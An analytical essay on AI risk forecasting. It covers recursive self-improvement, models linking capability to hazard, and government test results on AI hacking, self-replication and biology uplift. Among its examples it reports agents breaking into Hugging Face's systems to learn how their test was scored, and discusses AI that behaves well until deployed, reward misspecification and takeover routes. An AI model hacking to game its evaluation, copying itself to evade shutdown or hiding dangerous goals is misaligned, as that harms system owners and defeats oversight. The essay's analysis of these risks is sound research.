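Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use standard growth models to argue that growth could be explosive even if each discovery takes more work than the last. In these models, doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and better technology raises it further. An economy can reinvest its output in more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, reinvestment could expand both. A larger AI workforce would also make more discoveries, so doubling the inputs would more than double output, and growth could accelerate.

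Von Foerster's population formula relied on a similar loop, which broke when people had fewer children. AI companies, by contrast, have a strong incentive to spend extra income on more AI labour. But they need chips and electricity, and regulators could slow or block this. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible and that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

Whether the extra labour can overcome diminishing returns depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, or r. This is roughly the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the technology doubles the effective workforce. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, as with p in the growth equation.

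In Bloom's chip figures, a doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014 comes to about 21 doublings. Sustaining that pace took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, or about four doublings, so r was about 5. Thorstad's main example of falling productivity therefore comes from a field whose returns were far above the threshold. Chip progress didn't become explosive, because better chips hadn't replaced the researchers who designed them. Returns are much lower elsewhere, and for the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.3.

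For AI itself, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates are uncertain and come from limited historical data. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies, because a return measured over past progress may not last through the next thousandfold improvement.

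The historical estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from more computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion appears impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, this obstacle mostly disappears. Companies already use very small models to predict some things about large ones, but it's unclear from the evidence how much they can learn this way.

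### How much research AI does now

AI's share of the work has risen quickly. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for the index.

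AI's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with tasks that people still lead, or smaller, since supervising AI takes time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that AI able to design its own successor without people doesn't exist yet and "is not inevitable".

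Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and work out how much one extra point would have to help:

1. Suppose a one-point gain raises research productivity by 15%.
2. Algorithms then become about 15% more efficient. The economists infer this from past growth, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year.
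3. More efficient algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. On past evidence, a 15% increase adds about one point to the index, since 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1.

The first point then produces a second, which can produce a third, without more staff or chips. So 15% is the threshold for what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

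A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9%, each point gained by other means brings a little over half a point more, which brings another third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the total would be about 1.4 points. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

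The threshold is uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and make the loop already strong enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher.

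The 9% is also an average over a year or more in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may contribute more per point. Chan and colleagues, who cite this calculation, believe the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. Two of the paper's economists write in a note about it for METR (2026) that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

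### An explosion in one corner

AI might accelerate only part of its own development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making a program run faster, and less with finding a new design for the whole model.

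Similarly, a system might become excellent at improving algorithms while progressing slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It could still spread to other work, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and computing power will produce more and more waste and repetition. It concludes that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. This is a version of the "complexity brake" argument that Allen and Greaves made against Kurzweil. The post still accepts nearly everything that people who expect faster-than-exponential growth say about how much of the work AI will do.

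Forecasts of automation are therefore distinct from forecasts of an explosion. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Such a system would complete the loop, but it wouldn't show that r is above 1. In August 2025, METR surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) more directly about acceleration, asking whether growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

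Some forecasters have since become more confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback below the threshold, so an explosion in 2027 would require it to cross within about a year of their estimate.

### What a loop would change in the argument

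A strong feedback loop would strengthen step 2, the claim that capability will keep growing exponentially, more than any other step. It would weaken the objection that investors can't keep increasing their spending, because better software could drive progress on existing chips. While the loop lasted, an exponential forecast would be too low.

A feedback loop in AI research would also affect step 4, the claim that nothing offsets the added hazard. Both Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place. But AI that can do AI research can also do some safety research, so the loop would speed up some of the work that could offset the hazard.

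None of this supports step 3, the claim that the hazard rises in step with capability. The feedback equations, like Kurzweil's, have no term for harm. An AI system that worked out how to train its successor with a tenth of the computing power could raise the successor's score by about 15 points on Epoch's index. How much more dangerous those 15 points would make the successor is a separate question, and the answer would be the same if human researchers had taken a year to achieve the gain.

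## If capability doubles, does the risk double?

A few writers add a term for harm to the growth equations. Shovelain and Turchin, in a 2018 draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, conclude that exponential growth in technology raises the risk of a global catastrophe from negligible to almost certain in about ten years, a period they call a "dangerous decade".

Their model counts the groups with access to a dangerous technology and gives each the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in any year. With n groups over T years,

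chance of survival = (1 − p)^(n × T)

If 100 groups each have a 0.001% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk takes about a century to reach 10%. Shovelain and Turchin then assume that falling prices make the number of groups grow exponentially. In their main example, the cumulative risk rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years, and making each group ten times less dangerous delays this rise by only about five years.

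The example wrongly multiplies the final number of groups by the whole elapsed time, as if all the groups had existed from the start. Adding up the hazard as the groups appear lowers the risk from 98.7% to about 36%. This delays near-certainty by only four or five years, because exponential growth soon makes up for almost any correction to the starting point.

A simpler model from forum discussions assumes that AI risk is proportional to the available computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, the cumulative risk takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. A 10% risk by 2040 would then imply a 90% risk by about 2049.

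Both models assume a link between capability and danger that still needs to be proved. Shovelain and Turchin explicitly ignore motives, so in their model the thousandth group to get the technology is as likely to misuse it as the first. Neither model accounts for people getting better at defence.

### Possible links between capability and danger

If society's response stays the same, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula reduces to

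hazard rate = c × Aᵅ

where A now stands for AI capability. If the exponent α is 1 and A is the time horizon, the hazard doubles whenever the horizon does. On Epoch's index, the same hazard would rise by about 19% per point.

Risk could plausibly rise in proportion to capability if AI increases the number of people able to carry out an attack. Suppose a new model makes a weapon easier to build, and twice as many people can now build one. If the new people are as likely to try as those who already could, the risk doubles.

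The exponent can also be above 1. Shovelain and Turchin point out that because wealth is very unequal, a lower price brings in many more buyers. They use a US estimate that halving a tool's price triples the number of people who can afford it, which gives an exponent of about 1.6. If doubling AI capability doubled both the number of attackers and each attacker's chance of success, the exponent would be 2.

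An exponent below 1 makes sense if attackers need things that AI doesn't supply. AI might double the number of people who know how to make a pathogen, but most of the newcomers would still lack a laboratory or any wish to kill. With an exponent of 0.25, capability has to grow sixteenfold before the hazard doubles.

Risk could rise suddenly if AI supplies a missing step. Someone who can complete only four of the five steps in making a weapon can't make it, but could with help on the fifth. Risk can also rise suddenly when attacks exceed what a defence can handle. A security team that can stop 50 break-ins a day may stop every attempt now, but if AI lets attackers attempt 500 a day, at least 450 will succeed.

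Real thresholds are usually less abrupt. If a plan has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right half the time, the whole plan works about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it works 11% of the time, at 95% it works 60% of the time, and at 99% it works 90% of the time. The danger rises steeply and then levels off, or saturates, because no plan can succeed more than 100% of the time. Once a target is completely exposed, a more capable attacker adds little danger.

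The risk could also rise and then fall. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI systems that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines, perhaps a universal one. Vaccines need trials and factories, so the risk might grow for some years before they caught up. Shovelain and Turchin describe a grimmer way for the risk to fall, in which a smaller catastrophe halts technological progress before a larger one becomes possible.

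### The same ten years with different links

Suppose capability starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every year, reaching 512 in year 9. The table uses made-up hazard rates to illustrate the arithmetic, and every row has the same capability trend.

| Link | Hazard in year 0 | Hazard in year 9 | Cumulative risk after 5 years | Cumulative risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.1% | 51% | 3.1% | 64% |
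| Exponent of 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| No link | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Threshold: no hazard below 100-fold capability, 1% a year above it | 0 | 1% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Saturation: doubles every year up to a limit of 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Rise then fall: doubles until year 3, then halves every year | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

Even if we knew the capability trend exactly, the ten-year risk could therefore be anywhere between 1% and 64%. With an exponent of 2, the cumulative risk would be higher still, reaching 29% after five years and 74% after six.

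These links are hard to tell apart in the early years. After five years, the risk is similar under the proportional link (3.1%) and the saturating one (2.5%). Under the threshold link it is still zero, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that AI is safe.

The ten-year totals can also be misleading. A hazard with an exponent of 0.25 gives almost the same risk over the decade as one that rises and then falls. But over the next ten years, the hazard with the exponent of 0.25 keeps growing and adds a risk of about 13%, while the other adds about 0.01%.

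Someone unsure which link is right might average the results. With equal weight on the proportional link, the exponent of 0.25, no link and the threshold, the average risk is about 18%, and the proportional link contributes 16 of those percentage points. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach very different estimates if they give the proportional link different weights.

### Bostrom's urn

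In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and points out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

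Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the imaginary recipe had worked, banning physics research would only have delayed its rediscovery. Among billions of people, some would have used such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened.

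The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society changes fundamentally. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The changes needed would include much stronger policing and global governance, because states cannot now stop every small group from doing harm or reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate.

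In Bostrom's account, the danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. He imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year to build a weapon. If they could make one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive even if such teams existed. But if the same skill and effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

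The urn analogy is a good argument for thresholds but a weaker one for exponentially growing danger. Suppose each doubling of capability brings the same number of inventions, and each invention is equally likely to be an immediately fatal black ball. If capability doubles every year, people draw the same number of balls every year, so the hazard stays constant.

If inventions instead remain dangerous after people make them, the hazard builds up. Suppose each doubling of capability adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual hazard. Over the ten years in the table, the hazard would rise linearly from 0.1% to 1%, for a cumulative risk of 5.4%. The number of dangerous inventions would have to double every year for the cumulative risk to reach the 64% given by the proportional link.

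Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He also allows that a vulnerability can close if people develop an affordable defence.

### AI systems that seek power

Bostrom's urn applies to all technology. The power-seeking argument gives a reason to think that AI in particular becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Bales and colleagues describe three ways an AI system might gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, and each suggests a different relationship between capability and risk.

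AI systems could gain dangerous amounts of power in several ways. One is exceptional ability at tasks such as persuasion or weapons research. This suggests a threshold, because a system that is slightly too weak will probably fail if it tries to take over. Another is numbers, since software is easy to copy and many systems might cooperate. The number of copies depends on the available computing power, so this route comes closest to the proportional model in the forum discussions. People might also hand over power, for instance by letting AI control military drones, and then the danger depends on what people decide as well as on what the systems can do.

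Bales and colleagues discuss two systems that learned the wrong goal without being very capable. Researchers rewarded one system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another learned to collect shields as protection from monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These mistakes were harmless because the systems couldn't affect anything outside a game. The same kind of mistake would do more damage in a more capable system, so greater capability can raise the risk even if bad goals don't become more common.

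A sufficiently capable system might also behave well during development and become dangerous only once people deploy it. The observed hazard would then stay near zero until the threshold, and the good behaviour of earlier systems would be poor evidence about later ones.

Critics question whether greater capability must bring dangerous goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals and might abandon the harmful ones. Bales and colleagues answer that plenty of people have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection changing their minds. Eric Drexler makes an objection that is harder to dismiss. He argues that developers can build advanced AI without giving it goals of the relevant kind, and if they do, capability can grow without this danger growing too. It is less clear that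 they will, because systems that pursue goals are useful.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think risk is much less closely tied to capability. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They argue that the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence doesn't automatically provide it.

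That September, after renaming their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument. They hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. In between, someone has to turn a model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene, so they worry less about how fast capability grows. For the same reason, they think most defences belong outside the model. Filtering out fraudulent emails, for example, works better than trying to build an AI that can't write them.

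Their evidence includes how slowly people adopt new capabilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also cite a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, which predicted AI's technical progress very accurately but got its effects on society mostly wrong. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened on the scale they feared, while the mental health problems linked to chatbots surprised most observers.

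These examples show that capability is a poor guide to effects on society, but not that the effects will be small. The chatbot harms were worse than most people expected.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues in reply that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still rely on decades-old statistical methods for many predictions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures differ partly because "using AI" can mean anything from typing up notes to choosing a treatment.

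The AI Futures Project has a stronger point about AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use their own systems, and can put a new model to work at once. If AI research is the first job that AI transforms, slow adoption in hospitals offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

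Slow economic change may also be a poor guide to danger. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that many things have to go right before AI becomes really useful in the economy. An attacker may need fewer of them to go right. A bank can't use software that fails nine times out of ten, but it may be good enough for a criminal who can try a thousand times. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes a critic with roughly this view, who accepts that AI looks like a normal technology in the economic data but expects it to become dangerous quickly in fields such as hacking and biology. The essay answers that governments should make society more resilient rather than restrict what companies release.

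A hacking incident in 2026 weakened the claim that harm begins with deployment. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents, hundreds of them got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being scored. The break-in did not require anyone to buy a product or change how they worked. If giving the agents tools and weak safeguards counts as deployment, then deployment starts inside the laboratory, and the long chain that Narayanan and Kapoor describe becomes much shorter.

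*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) replies that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require adequate investment in new ones. The danger then depends on how capability compares with control, so a company whose safety work is slow has more reason to worry about the speed of development.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden threshold. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, summarises one from May 2025 as "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". Their later position is slightly different, in that they want to detect when AI agents pass thresholds in particular fields. They regard passing these thresholds as necessary for major effects but not always sufficient. That fits the example of the five-step weapon, since the last step is useless to someone who lacks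 the materials.

### Bombs, aeroplanes and DNA

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. If so, earlier technologies should give some idea of how risk changes as capability grows.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had the explosive power of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, had the power of about 50 million tons. Between those years, the explosive power of the largest bomb doubled about every seventeen months on average. The number of warheads also grew, reaching a peak of 70,000 in 1986, according to Bostrom.

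The chance of nuclear war didn't grow nearly that fast. If it had started at 0.01% a year and risen in proportion to the largest bomb, it would have been about 33% a year by 1961. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for the next thirty years would have been about 1 in 20,000.

Some military advances probably made war less likely. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a surprise attack, partly because they had missiles on submarines that an enemy couldn't find. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe this made the situation more stable, since neither side could win by attacking first. A technology that made submarines easy to track would have had the opposite effect. Someone trying to predict the danger would have needed to know which capability was improving.

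The damage that a nuclear war could do grew enormously after 1945. No country then had enough bombs to devastate civilisation, but a few decades later two did. The potential damage seems to have crossed a threshold and then levelled off, because tens of thousands of extra warheads mostly threatened places that others could already destroy. The world now has roughly 12,000 warheads, a sixth of the peak, and they could still cause a catastrophe.

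Other nuclear dangers came from ignorance. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before a 1954 test called Castle Bravo, physicists calculated that the bomb would have the power of 6 million tons of TNT. It had the power of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Bostrom says we were lucky that the mistake came in 1954 and not in 1945. The danger of igniting the atmosphere came with the first explosion and didn't depend on how quickly arsenals grew later.

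Aviation shows that danger can fall while the use of a technology grows. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying between 1968 and 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. At the old rate, nearly 13,000 people would die each year in 4.5 billion boardings. Fewer than 300 died in 2019, compared with more than 2,000 in 1972.

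Airlines, manufacturers and regulators made flying safer by investigating crashes and fixing the causes. No single crash was bad enough to stop this learning, and the same has been true of computer viruses. These records are less useful for judging a danger that produces no small failures first, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can take control.

Biotechnology is a closer parallel to AI because it may give small groups the ability to do great harm. According to America's National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so the price halved about every fourteen months. Making DNA matters more for weapons than reading it, and the price of making it has fallen too, from roughly $10 a letter around 2000 to less than 10 cents. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built the polio virus from its published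 sequence of about 7,500 letters. In 2018 a Canadian team described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox with more than 200,000 letters, from mail-order DNA.

Deaths from biological attacks haven't risen with AI capability. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and no known biological attack since then has killed as many.

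The cost of DNA doesn't seem to have held attackers back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. It later turned to nerve gas and killed at least thirteen people on the city's underground. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who already had the skills and the anthrax.

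This history supports an exponent well below 1 for cheap DNA, but we can't assume the same for AI. If a shortage of skill stopped most attackers, an AI system that supplied the skill would remove the obstacle that kept risk from rising much as DNA got cheaper. Experiments are needed to find out whether current systems do this.

Twenty-five years without another attack as deadly as the anthrax letters also prove less than they seem to. If the chance of such an attack were 5% a year, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing none in that time. Even at 12% a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. The record rules out a risk that doubled every year, unless it started very small, but it doesn't rule out one that grew severalfold.

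### Why survivors' records understate the danger

Survivor bias is a deeper problem with using the historical record to judge extinction risk. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so historians will always find that it hasn't happened yet, however high the risk has been.

If 1,000 worlds like ours each had a 1% chance of human extinction every year, about 450 would still have people in them after eighty years, compared with about 992 if the annual chance were 0.01%. Historians in all the surviving worlds would have recorded no extinctions, so those in the more dangerous worlds would be badly wrong if they concluded from that record that their risk was close to zero.

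Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence of safety. Suppose they may, and someone starts out thinking the two hazards are equally likely. Eighty years of survival should then raise that person's confidence in the lower hazard from 50% to about 69%, a modest change given that one hazard is a hundred times the other.

The bias is strongest for events that leave no one to record them. It hardly affects aviation statistics, because a plane crash doesn't remove the people who count crashes. Nuclear war is in between. Even a very large one would probably have left survivors, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is real evidence about the chance of nuclear war, but much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. Researchers estimating the chance of extinction have to rely more on near misses, smaller disasters, and an understanding of how the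 technology could kill everyone.

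## Have the measured dangers grown along with capability?

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the chance of extinction, so researchers look for earlier signs that AI is becoming dangerous. They test AI systems for dangerous skills, track the harm AI has already done, and ask experts how likely a catastrophe is.

When the chances are small, the hazard rate is roughly a product:

hazard rate = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe

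An attempt can be a person using AI as a weapon, or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. Tests of dangerous skills are evidence of how likely an attempt is to succeed, though testers usually remove many real-world obstacles. Records of attacks and accidents are evidence of how many attempts occur, nearly all of them far too small to be catastrophic. Experts who give a probability of catastrophe are estimating the combined effect of the number of attempts and their chance of success, and nobody can check those estimates.

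### Hacking tests

The steepest measured rise is in hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability with time horizons like METR's. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives models self-contained problems in finding and exploiting security weaknesses and reports the horizon at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

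In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump.

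The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The estimates for the best models are much less certain, because AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people took on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

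Each of these problems tests a narrow skill, but an attack on a company requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

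Mythos Preview completed about 1.4 times as many steps as Opus 4.6, but it finished 30% of its attacks while Opus 4.6 finished none. The share of attacks completed is probably the better guide to danger, because an intruder halfway through a company's network is a serious problem but a complete takeover is much worse. This share also behaves like the thresholds described earlier.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would finish exactly three of ten attempts about one time in six, and exactly six about as often. But the later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed. Cooling Tower is a range involving industrial control systems, and hacking industrial equipment could cause physical harm.

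By December AISI had a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no way in deliberately left by its designers. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

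The median cost of a successful run also fell, from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A lower price could raise the number of attempts as well as their success rate, since more people can afford to try.

Mathur also reports that a setup error put both models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security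 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The Zero Energy results can't give a growth rate because one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded. The test shows that hacking ability passed a certain level, but not by how much. AISI thinks the models can do more than it observed, and describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

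### Tests of self-replication

AISI also tests skills that an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. A system that could do this would be much harder to shut down. Success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The success rate rose twelvefold in two years, from 5% to 60%, but it can't rise twelvefold again because it can't exceed 100%. Steady progress on a scale like Epoch's, which follows the odds of success, could produce this rise. The odds of success increased about 28-fold, from 1:19 to 3:2. Two more years at the same pace would take the success rate from 60% to about 98%, a smaller gain in percentage points even though progress hadn't slowed.

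Passing these tests is also easier than escaping. A system that had to complete four such tasks in a row, with a 60% chance of success at each, would complete all four only 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it. And testing whether a model can copy itself when asked doesn't show whether it would try without being asked.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the results depend heavily on whether researchers test people's written plans or their lab work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet. If AI also made them that much more likely to succeed in the lab, it would have greatly increased the number of people able to recreate a virus.

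Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

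The three core tasks were completed by 4 of 77 people (5.2%) in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to show that AI reduced people's chances of success, and with so few successes, the result is also compatible with AI more than doubling those chances.

Other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In their model, the probability that AI helped is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

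The participants' experience helps explain why AI models can beat experts on written biology tests yet be of limited help to a beginner. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most.

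If the number of potential attackers grows in proportion to the number of people who can do the work, and nothing else changes, an effect of 1.4 would raise the hazard from novices by about 40%. The increase could also plausibly be zero or about 160%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because AI models have improved since 2025 and people may have become better at using them. But the study could also overstate the hazard, because the researchers provided a working laboratory and didn't require participants to acquire materials.

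Before the trial began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high. The forecasters and specialists also expected AI to make success more than twice as likely, which is higher than the trial's best estimate but within its margin of error.

### Attacks in the real world

Cyberattackers don't seem to face the same obstacles as novice biologists. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency links the rise to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers weren't exploiting any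 new kind of weakness, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

AI was raising the number of attempts in the formula more clearly than the destructiveness of each one. The NCSC likewise found in its annual review, summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, that AI had not made any new class of attack possible in the attacks it observed. That evidence comes from the months before AISI's December tests, in which the best models got into a network without a planted route.

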